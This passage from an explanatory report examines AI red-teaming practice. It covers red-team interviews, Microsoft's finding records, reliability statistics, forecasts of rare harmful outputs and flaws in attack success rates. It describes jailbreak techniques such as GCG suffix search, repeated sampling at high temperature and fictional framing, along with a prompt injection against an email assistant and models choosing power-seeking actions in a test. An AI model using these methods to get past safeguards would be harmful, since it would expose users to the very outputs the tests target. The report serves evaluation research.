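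Mylius also examined the safety frameworks that leading AI developers had at the time. They mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but described no systematic method for finding hazards. One possible objection to adopting such a method is the effort it takes. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied STPA to the reliability of a service. Google estimated that finding the defects they identified earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The company made this estimate about its own service in hindsight, and it concerns ordinary service failures.

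### How AI red teams choose

The survey *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and colleagues, 2024) found no consensus on what a red-teaming exercise should cover, how to organise it or how to judge its results. Majumdar and colleagues report a concern among researchers that some red-teaming is more of a performance than a way to reduce risk.

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people about how they work with red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts or conversations that researchers use to provoke harmful answers. Twelve of them had created their own datasets and ten had reused existing ones. The team searched public repositories, identified 107 suitable people and invited 76, starting with those whose work had the most downloads, citations and similar signs of influence. The interviews lasted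 40 to 60 minutes.

Twenty of the 22 participants thought of red-teaming as a search through possible prompts for ones that make the model fail. The other two, who had backgrounds in language processing, treated it as detecting unacceptable content. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible inputs of just ten tokens, most of them nonsense. Participants therefore cared about coverage, diversity and efficiency. But a team can only tell how much it has covered if it has a list of what there is to cover. A hazard analysis is one way to make such a list.

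Participants who reused a dataset generally adopted its categories of harm. One participant used a dataset with 14 categories and found that many of its prompts described the same harmful action in different words. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from a dataset because he disagreed with its labels. A participant who selected mostly illegal activities explained that he considered false news about celebrities less severe. He was judging severity, much as the first score in FMEA does, but he did so alone and without a scale.

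People who built datasets from scratch also had to decide what to include. A team that studied stigmas collected examples from people and from the literature, then kept the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. Two participants used real conversations. One fixed 22 categories in advance, and the other grouped the conversations into six types of risk afterwards. Fixed categories make results easier to compare, but sorting afterwards can reveal unexpected harms.

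Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that 19 of their 22 participants tested single messages, and only three studied longer conversations. A model may refuse a harmful request at first but comply after several turns, and tests of single messages miss such failures. All 22 participants had a computing background, and none reported working with experts from other fields specifically on red-teaming language models. Participants rarely considered who would be at risk, and made little allowance for children or older users.

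The sample limits how widely these findings apply. Fifteen participants were PhD students, and only three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to take part. The study also excluded work on images, code and security exploits. One participant described the field as about a year and a half old, counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so the interviews may reflect practice around 2024. They provide little evidence of how large AI companies test agents today.

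*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 operations that Microsoft's internal team carried out between 2021 and October 2024, covering over 100 products. The team starts with the possible impact and works backwards to the ways of causing it. It considers what a system can do and where people will use it. A small model may contain too little information about weapons to need testing for that danger. The same model poses more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write stories.

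The team describes each finding with five entries:

- System: the model or application under test.
- Actor: the person whom the testers imitate, who may be a criminal or an ordinary user.
- Tactics, techniques and procedures: the stages of the attack, the methods and the steps needed to reproduce it.
- Weakness: the flaw that makes the failure possible.
- Impact: the harm that follows.

In one example, the system is an assistant that summarises email, the actor is a scammer, the technique is a prompt injection, and the weakness is that the model confuses instructions with data. If the user follows a malicious link, the impact might be stolen data or harmful software on the user's computer.

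Starting from impact resembles the first step of STPA, and including ordinary users covers failures that involve no attacker. But a hazard analysis also records dangers that testers have not yet produced. Microsoft's five entries describe a failure that the team has found or imagined, and they do not include its likelihood, a severity score or the number of failed attempts. A reader can learn from these records how a product broke, but not which hazards the team looked for and did not find.

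Majumdar and colleagues want red-teaming to begin much earlier, and propose doing it at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, a red team would ask whether the problem needs AI and get those involved to state what the system must never do. This statement would serve much the same purpose as the list of losses in STPA. Majumdar and colleagues draw on experience in computer security, but they present no trial in which an early red team found more hazards than a late one.

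Interviews can reveal why people chose a target, which might not be clear from watching them. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues chose interviews partly for that reason and partly because companies and academic teams keep much of this work confidential. They read participants' published work beforehand to reduce the risk that participants would idealise what they remembered. Participants still can't report hazards they never thought of. Microsoft's account is also limited because the company chose which of its own operations to describe. Researchers could find out what red teams miss by giving the same product to a red team and a group using STPA and comparing the hazards each group lists, but none of these studies did so.

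### The dispute over the parent discipline

Specialists disagree about which older discipline AI red-teaming belongs to. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha and colleagues, 2025) classifies it as a branch of cyber red-teaming. In 2024, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, placed it within ordinary software testing and evaluation. Experts cited by CSET see much of it as boundary testing under another name. The choice matters in practice because each discipline is strong on different norms of the seven.

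Cyber red teams imitate a particular kind of intruder and agree beforehand with the system's owner on what they may attack, so the attacker is stated (norm 4) and the test is partly contained (norm 6). Microsoft's practice supports the comparison with AI red-teaming, because its AI red team grew out of the company's security work and still looks for data theft and similar damage. But the comparison leaves out much of what can go wrong, because people such as the customer with the smoking heater and the doctor who misreads an alert are not intruders. An intrusion exercise also tends to end when the team gets in, so it does little to show how performance declines as conditions get harder (norm 3).

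Software testers work from a specification, which defines where the product should work (norm 1) and which results count as a pass (norm 5). They also rerun old tests after each change, as norm 7 requires. Majumdar and colleagues compare red-teaming to acceptance testing, in which customers check that software does what they ordered. They want teams to track each problem and check that fixing it doesn't cause a new one.

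Language models, however, rarely have a complete specification. The ticket program could have an exact rule that a discount starts at 18, but participants in the 2026 study could not agree as precisely on what was harmful. Two were unsure whether a model that supplies song lyrics on request violates copyright. Another, who worked abroad, hesitated over questions about smoking cannabis because the law there differed from his home country's. CISA's classification is useful for a shop that can write down its return policy, but less useful for a general chatbot whose developer has not decided which answers are acceptable.

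Boundary testing would fit norm 3 best if testers approached a boundary in steps. They could lengthen a conversation one turn at a time, or give attackers an hour, then a day, then a week. The 19 participants who tested single messages did not increase conversation length in this way. Extracting the fake card number at DEF CON did not locate a boundary either. AISI's figures in hours and FAR.AI's figures in dollars come closer to a measured load.

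Each classification therefore describes some exercises better than others. Microsoft's email example resembles cyber red-teaming, a fixed list of prompts resembles software testing with a disputed specification, and a public contest resembles an informal search for boundaries. The strongest methods for norm 2, the prior list of hazards, come from safety engineering, which is not one of the three proposed parent fields. A security team can list ways a criminal might misuse the shop's chatbot, and a software team can check its answers against the return policy, but someone must also consider what happens if the safety team sends a recall notice to the wrong department.

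## How much a finite number of tests can show

After testers choose which failures to look for, they must decide how many tests to run. A thousand tests without a failure may be enough for a product with a few hundred users but far too few for one that answers millions of questions a day. Engineers worked out the arithmetic for aircraft software in the early 1990s, and most of it applies to language models as long as nobody chooses inputs to cause a failure.

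### A billion hours of testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered programs whose failure could kill people, such as an airliner's flight-control software. Let p be the probability that the program fails on any one input, and K the number of inputs it receives in an hour. The program runs for t hours without failing only if it handles all Kt inputs correctly, so its probability of failing at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt). When p is tiny, this is almost exactly 1 − e^(−λt), where λ = Kp is the failure rate per hour.

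Suppose the requirement is at most one failure in a billion hours, a failure rate of λ = 10^−9 per hour. A program that only just meets it will run for a billion hours on average, or about 114,000 years, before it fails. If a program passes by running without failure for the whole test, and one that falls short of the requirement is to have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing, testers must choose a test time T for which e^(−λT) = 0.05, which is about three billion hours.

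Testing many copies at once shortens the time needed, but not enough to be practical. For a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour flight, Butler and Finelli calculated that 10,000 copies would have to run for 114 years to produce one expected failure. They added that such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

Fixing faults and extrapolating the improvement doesn't solve the problem either. In an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, one program's failure probability per input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent as programmers removed successive bugs. Butler and Finelli extrapolated this trend to the reliability that flight controls need. They calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

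One of the ways engineers have responded to this arithmetic is redundancy, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the computer takes a majority vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two of the three will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written and ran them on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

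Testing can't easily show that failures are independent where independence matters most. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, yet the system would be hundreds of times less reliable than if the failures were independent. A chatbot with a filter raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. To support the claim that the chatbot and filter together let through no more than 1 harmful request in 10,000, testers would have to send about 30,000 harmful requests and see none get through.

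Mathematical proof is another way to address the limits of testing. A proof that a program follows its specification covers every permitted input without running any of them, but it cannot correct a wrong specification. In the most likely explanation for the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, the software did what its programmers had written. A general chatbot has no complete specification, so its overall behaviour cannot be proved correct.

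Some standards rely on evidence about how developers built the software. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) explains that the international standard IEC 61508 sets a reliability requirement for a safety function, but for the software part it recommends development methods and doesn't require developers to demonstrate reliability. Ladkin and Littlewood knew of very few cases in which anyone had done so. Careful methods may well prevent mistakes, but using them doesn't show how often the software will fail.

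In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini accepted the limits of testing and argued for more modest claims. On their analysis, someone who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for a year without failing should give it about an even chance of surviving another year. The evidence supports a prediction over a period similar to the test, but not one a thousand times longer. Designers can then rely on the software only to the extent that the evidence supports and add other safeguards for the rest. For a safety system that may fail once in 1,000 demands, the requirement in Ladkin and Littlewood's table is about 3,000 demands without failure, which is often practical.

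### The rule of three

The same reasoning applies when testers count answers instead of hours. If a model fails with probability p, the chance of n answers without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would still occur 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

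If a model gives 1,000 answers without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3 per cent. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5 in 100 tests of this size would produce no failures. The result is compatible with about 3,000 failures in a million uses, though the true number may be zero.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applied this arithmetic to eight published test sets. The table gives the probability that a test finds no failures, for different true failure rates.

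| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest set in the review has 2,100. A clean result on AdvBench is strong evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 100, but a model with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would still get a clean result about 95% of the time. Kaur, who works at a company laboratory, does not claim the mathematics is new, and the calculation is easy to check.

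The number of tests should also depend on how harmful a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who initially thinks two failure rates are equally likely, one half the other, and who judges releasing the worse model to be 100 times as harmful as delaying the better one. If the higher rate is 1 in 100, the regulator needs about 915 clean answers before approving a release. If it is 1 in 10,000, the regulator needs about 92,000.

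Published results do not always include the numbers needed for this calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared results at or near zero from several developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at one task, while Anthropic's counted tasks and allowed 30 attempts at each. Google's Gemini report counted a task as solved if any of between 5 and 30 attempts succeeded. A "0%" reported without the number of trials is even harder to interpret, because no failures in 20 trials leaves an upper bound of about 14 per cent on the failure rate, while none in 20,000 leaves 0.015 per cent.

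### What the bound assumes

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but many test sets contain groups of similar prompts made from the same template. If prompts come in groups of 25 and the results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. A thousand prompts then carry roughly as much information as 294 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.3 per cent to about 1 per cent. Kaur warns that this correction is only approximate.

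Repeated answers to the same prompt cause a similar problem. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic described its tests of the model. Testers sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced at least one harmful answer. A reader can estimate the share of prompts that can produce a harmful answer, but not the share of answers that are harmful, which is more relevant to users.

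Ladkin and Littlewood also require testers to detect every failure, which for language models means that the judge must never miss a harmful answer. If the judge misses half of the harmful answers at random and passes all 1,000 answers in a test, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is about 0.6 per cent instead of 0.3.

Finally, testers and users must draw their inputs from the same distribution, and Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two distributions be strictly identical. Some industrial software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into a maintenance mode. Years of faultless records may not contain that combination. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produces it, the software will fail, even though the new inputs differ from the old ones in only that respect. Language models face much larger differences between test and use,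 even without an attacker.

### Small probabilities under repetition

If a prompt elicits a harmful answer with probability p, the chance of at least one harmful answer in K independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. When p is 1 in 10,000, a user who asks 100 times has a 1 per cent chance of getting one. The chance rises to 9.5 per cent after 1,000 attempts, 63 per cent after 10,000, and 95 per cent after 30,000. A program can send that many requests unless the provider limits or blocks it.

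Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five small safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. For each request, they generated one answer by always choosing the most likely token, then sampled 10,000 answers at ordinary randomness settings. They used a judge program to classify which answers were harmful.

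| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Two models that tied on single answers ended up ten percentage points apart. Some of the increase could come from the judge's mistakes, because wrongly flagging 1 safe answer in 10,000 would be enough to mark about 63 per cent of the requests. Olmo's low figure suggests that the judge wrongly flags answers less often than that, at least for Olmo. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

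Taking a few answers per prompt helps to find only common failures. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the verdict on a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict on 20 answers for 92.5 per cent of prompts, and using three answers raised this to 95 per cent. But a majority verdict is the wrong standard for a failure that must not happen even once, because it can class a prompt as safe when several of the 20 answers are harmful.

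### Forecasting failures that tests have not yet produced

The rule of three uses only the fact that no failure occurred. A refusal can provide more information, because one prompt may have a 1 in 50 chance of producing a harmful answer and another a 1 in 50 million chance, even if the model refuses both today. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these chances, called elicitation probabilities, to forecast failures in much larger numbers of queries. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, and they tested Anthropic's models.

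They forecast three quantities:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0.5.
- Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each query once. If the probabilities are p1 to pn, it equals 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)…(1 − pn).

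Worst-query risk and aggregate risk can differ greatly. If each of 10,000 queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the worst-query risk is 0.01 per cent but the aggregate risk is 63 per cent.

The forecasts rely on extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest of many values, such as the highest flood in a century. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three families of curves. Jones and colleagues assumed the Gumbel family and converted each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.

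For a Gumbel curve, the probability that a score exceeds x is 1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)), where μ sets the curve's position and β its spread. When x is large, ε = e^(−(x − μ)/β) is small and 1 − e^(−ε) is almost equal to ε. The logarithm of the probability is therefore close to −(x − μ)/β, which is a straight line when plotted against x. The top scores of individual queries also follow a straight line, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds the same amount to the highest score that testers should expect.

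Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, 1 query in 100 scores above −2.2 (an elicitation probability of about 1 in 8,300) and 1 in 1,000 scores above −1.9 (about 1 in 800). A tenfold increase in queries raises the best score by 0.3, so the best of 100,000 queries should score about −1.3. That is a probability of about 1 in 39, far higher than for any query in the test.

Jones and colleagues fitted the line to the ten highest scores in each test. They chose the Gumbel family partly by analogy with how language models improve during training, so the case for the method depends mainly on whether its forecasts come true.

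To check them, the team used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training to write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base version of each, without the later training. They split the queries into small test sets and large sets that stood in for real use. In most experiments they measured how likely the model was to produce one particular harmful sentence, because they could calculate this from its token probabilities without sampling thousands of answers.

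When the team used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They compared the method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of focusing on the highest. Across all the test sizes, the new method's forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, and the baseline's by 2.4, or a factor of about 250. The new method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time and the baseline 72 per cent. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

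An average factor of 50 is still a large error. Jones and colleagues also report that 72 per cent of worst-query forecasts fell within a factor of ten. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28 per cent must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 3,000.

Forecasts of aggregate risk had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, against 2.5 for the baseline. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the team sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked the answers for a key term. The average error in worst-query risk was 0.17 orders of magnitude. The team also tested whether 100,000 standing instructions, such as telling the model to act as a sales assistant, would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking or similar actions in multiple-choice questions. The forecasts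 were again more accurate than the baseline's, though a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does with real tools.

Jones and colleagues name several limits. A line fitted through ten points can shift a good deal when the test set changes, and a small set may not reach the straight part of the curve. Their largest simulated deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test, whereas widely used models answer billions of queries. They gave no uncertainty range for individual forecasts. They also assumed that queries in deployment would come from the same distribution as the test queries and that attackers would not adapt to the model.

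### Later work on rare failures

Measuring an elicitation probability can take a great many samples, which had led the 2025 team to rely on one fixed sentence. Angell and colleagues reduced the number needed by using importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that harmful answers become common, then correct the estimate for the alteration. Suppose the altered model gives 100 harmful answers in 500, and each of those answers is 2,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original. The estimate for the original is 100/500 × 1/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. In their tests, this method took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple repetition, but it requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

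They also had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make the new versions more effective. Some rewordings changed the elicitation probability by several powers of ten. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's probability rose from about 1 in a million to 0.19. A low elicitation probability for one wording therefore gives little assurance that other wordings of the same request will have a low one too.

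Estimates for 30 per cent of these rewordings reliably predicted the worst cases in the other 70 per cent. But the team split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request almost certainly appeared in both groups. Failures on subjects the test did not cover would be harder to predict.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) extends the approach with a method for outsiders who can't inspect a model's internals. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the forecasting method to agents and trains them so that their results on a small set of tasks better predict their worst results on a large one.

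### When an attacker chooses the input

These methods estimate how often failures occur when inputs come from some distribution, so they do not give an upper bound on the success rate of an attacker who searches for inputs that fail. Suppose one prompt in a trillion makes a model comply every time. A million random tests would have about a one in a million chance of finding such a prompt, and ordinary users would hardly ever type one. An attacker who found one through a directed search, or read it on a forum, would succeed at every attempt.

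Testers can search for such prompts themselves, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* notes that a search shows where and how a model fails, not how often. Jones and colleagues add that a search can find failures too rare to matter, or miss serious ones because testers looked in the wrong place.

When a red team finds nothing, the number of trials is the number of independent searches, not the number of prompts. Kaur argues that an expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the previous answer, has run one trial. A second trial needs a different person, who starts over without the first expert's notes. If five independent experts all fail, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the next one's chance of success is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45 per cent. The bound applies only to experts with similar skill, time and tools.

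A team's failure to break a model is also stronger evidence that the model is acceptable if the team would probably have broken an unsafe one. Suppose a team breaks 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. A failed attempt is then nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one. If the team instead breaks 85 per cent of acceptable models, a failed attempt is only 1.5 times as likely. Testers can estimate how often a team breaks unsafe models by having it attack a model they know to be unsafe, but Kaur found that developers almost never report the result.

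### Certified robustness

Certified robustness provides a proof about a whole set of inputs, including ones an attacker chooses. Researchers developed it largely for programs that classify images. In randomised smoothing, the program classifies many copies of a picture with random noise added and picks the most common answer. Researchers can then calculate how much an attacker would have to alter the picture to change that answer. This resembles the calculation for a wing, which covers every load up to a stated limit.

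Such a limit is harder to define for text. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that the usual noise has no direct counterpart in language. A word can't be changed by 1 per cent in the way a pixel's brightness can.

SmoothLLM, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes, changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the model's answers to them. It works against attacks that depend on an exact string of characters, because a few changes break them. Its original guarantee assumed that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds in practice, because success rates decline gradually as more characters change. It instead allows for a small chance that the attack still succeeds, which makes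 the guarantee weaker but more realistic. An attack in persuasive ordinary prose may still work after a few characters change, in which case neither guarantee covers it.

If random changes break an attack in 80 per cent of copies of a prompt, a majority vote among nine copies would stop it about 98 per cent of the time. But the model would have to produce nine answers to every question, and the changes could spoil some answers to harmless questions. If the software makes new random changes each time, an attacker can also keep submitting the same prompt. By the formula for repeated attempts, the attacker would have an even chance of getting through within 35 submissions.

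## What an attack success rate measures

Researchers usually summarize a jailbreak test with a single number, the attack success rate. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 reported one. To understand what the rate measures and roughly how far off it can be, a reader has to know what the testers counted, who decided that an attack had succeeded, and which goals they tried.

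The attack success rate is the share of goals for which testers get at least one successful answer. A goal is something harmful that the attacker wants, usually written as a plain request, such as help with building a phishing website. If testers try 50 goals and succeed on 20, the rate is 0.40, regardless of how many answers they needed.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), a group at Microsoft, set out what such a number depends on in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They ask testers to state three things:

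- The success criterion: exactly which answers count as a failure of the model. The judge, whether a person or a program, only approximates this criterion.
- The distribution of goals: the whole population of harmful requests that the test set is meant to represent.
- The conditions: what the attacker knows, has access to and can spend, including the number of attempts.

Two attack success rates are comparable if they meet two requirements, conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that the underlying quantities are worth comparing. For example, it makes little sense to compare two-year survival after a new treatment with three-year survival after an old one, however many patients took part. Measurement validity means that each test measures the quantity it is meant to measure, so the requests must represent the goals and the judge must apply the criterion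 correctly.

### One answer against the best of 392

The group's main example is a 2023 comparison by Huang and colleagues of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. One attack, GCG, searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to the end of a request. The researchers ran the search for 500 steps and then generated one answer per request. The other attack, generation exploitation, varies settings such as temperature. For each request, they generated eight answers at each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring program chose the most promising one for the judge.

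The published rates were 0.31 for GCG and 0.89 for Huang and colleagues' own method, generation exploitation, which they concluded was more effective. But 0.31 estimates how often a single answer succeeds, while 0.89 is close to an estimate of how often at least one answer in 392 does. A request that fails 99 per cent of the time succeeds at least once in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99^392, or 0.98. Generation exploitation may still be the better attack, but comparing these two rates doesn't establish that. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that would also give GCG 392 chances, using the strings from 392 of its 500 steps.

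They then repeated part of the experiment with 100 requests and 49 answers to each request at every setting. The success rate for a single answer stayed at about 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature. To see how this can happen, suppose that at a low temperature two requests in ten always succeed and the other eight never do, while at a high temperature each of the ten succeeds 20 per cent of the time. The average is 0.2 in both cases, but after 49 attempts at each request, only two will have succeeded at the low temperature, while all ten will almost certainly have succeeded at least once at the high temperature.

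Repetition can also make a plain request score nearly as high as a sophisticated attack. A large study by Chu and colleagues gave each of 17 jailbreaks about 50 attempts per goal, but gave its baseline, the unaltered requests, only one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the study's 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0, and reached a success rate of 0.83. In the original study, the best jailbreak scored 0.88 on that model and most of the others scored below 0.6, though that study used a different judge. Anyone who proposes a new jailbreak should therefore show that it beats repeating the plain request the same number of times.

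The figure of 0.83 may be too high. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 plain requests to the same model 100 times each, at a more usual temperature of 0.8. The classifier that produced the 0.83 counted 80 per cent of these requests as successes, but an informal reading of the answers put the share at about 42 per cent. Repetition clearly matters, but the measured size of its effect depends on who or what judges the answers.

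Changing the number of attempts can even reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested one attack that wraps the request in a fictional scenario and another that keeps rewriting the request. On the open model Vicuna, the fictional scenario succeeded on 32 per cent of requests with one answer, and rewriting succeeded on 64 per cent with up to 25. When both could use at most five answers, the fictional scenario succeeded on 66 per cent and rewriting on 16 per cent. For this comparison, the team also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. They ran the experiment once on 50 requests and do not claim statistical significance.

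Researchers name these statistics inconsistently. Some use "Top-1" for the share of goals that at least one attack in a collection achieves, and others use it for the score of the best single attack across all goals. If ten attacks each achieve a different tenth of the goals, Top-1 is 100 per cent by the first definition and 10 per cent by the second.

### "Harmful" requests that break no policy

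Chu and colleagues wrote their 160 requests to violate the usage policies of companies such as OpenAI and Google. Without any jailbreak, models answered between 31 and 52 per cent of the requests, and more than 80 per cent in some categories, so either the models were very unsafe or the requests were not very harmful.

Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests. In the adult content category, one request was for tips on using adult dating apps and another was about how adult websites charge for subscriptions. No reasonable reading of the policies forbids either. They also checked the ten requests about political activities against the policy that OpenAI probably had at the time. Complying would clearly break the policy in one case and clearly not in two, and the other seven were borderline.

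Many of the political requests were questions about whether the model could do something forbidden, and they lacked the details it would need to do it. One was whether it could generate campaign materials for various demographic groups. Llama 3 replied that it could help, asked for more information, and seemed to treat the campaign as a marketing campaign. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 0.80 for political activities on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on them. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading.

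Success rates are also hard to compare between categories, because nobody has checked that the requests are equally difficult. A pupil who does better on an easy French test than on a hard mathematics test isn't necessarily better at French. The comparison makes sense if both sets of requests come from what people send to a deployed system, since the rates then describe what happens in use.

Other test sets have similar faults. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which introduces its own test, reports that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench ask for bomb-making instructions, so a single weakness can count 24 times. MaliciousInstruct includes a question about getting high on marijuana edibles, which are legal in many places, and GPT-4 readily answered it.

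### When the judge is wrong

Unlike Miller's fuzzing study, testing a language model requires someone to judge whether each answer is harmful, and errors in those judgments affect the attack success rate.

Let a be the true success rate. The judge's true positive rate, TPR, is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its false positive rate, FPR, is the share of unsuccessful answers that it wrongly counts as successes. Real successes make up a share a of the answers, and the judge counts TPR × a of them. The remaining share is 1 − a, from which it wrongly adds FPR × (1 − a). If each goal gets one answer, then

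expected rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

Chouldechova and colleagues give a case in which two systems each have a true rate of 0.5 and the judge is right about 80 per cent of the answers from both. One system nevertheless scores 0.60 on average and the other 0.46. These scores arise if the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on one system, and 0.76 and 0.16 on the other:

0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60
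0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46

A buyer would conclude that the system with 0.46 was safer, even though only the judge's mistakes differ. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a similar case from practice, in which changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models. With a set of rules as the judge, one attack's success rate was 24 per cent on Claude Haiku and 40 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a language model as the judge, the rates were 64 and 36 per cent.

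False alarms matter more as models get safer. If the true attack success rate is 1 per cent, and the judge has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05, the expected measured rate is 0.009 + 0.0495, or 5.85 per cent. That is almost six times the true rate, and about 85 per cent of the measured successes are false alarms.

If testers know the judge's error rates, they can solve the equation for the true rate:

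a = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Statisticians have used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models used as judges. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the pass mark instead. For a limit of 1 per cent on the true failure rate, the judge in the example above would need a pass mark of 5.85 per cent. Both methods require people to label a sample of answers so that testers can estimate TPR and FPR.

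A simpler correction multiplies the observed rate by the judge's precision, the share of its reported successes that are real. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), this reduced the rates from a dedicated classifier by about 16 per cent. The correction cannot restore successes that a judge misses, which was the main fault of the language models that the study used as judges. According to *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for agents that handle transactions, a reported rate of 0 per cent puts no limit on the true rate unless people have also checked some of the data. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that a judge's accuracy depends heavily on the attack and the model that produced the answers, so testers cannot measure its errors once and reuse the figures everywhere.

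Wan and colleagues compared eight judges on the same answers. They ran GCG on all 520 AdvBench requests against two older models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The first author labelled the 1,040 answers using a rule fixed beforehand and counted 48 successes. The table shows five of the eight judges.

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Successes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reader | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
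| Search for refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
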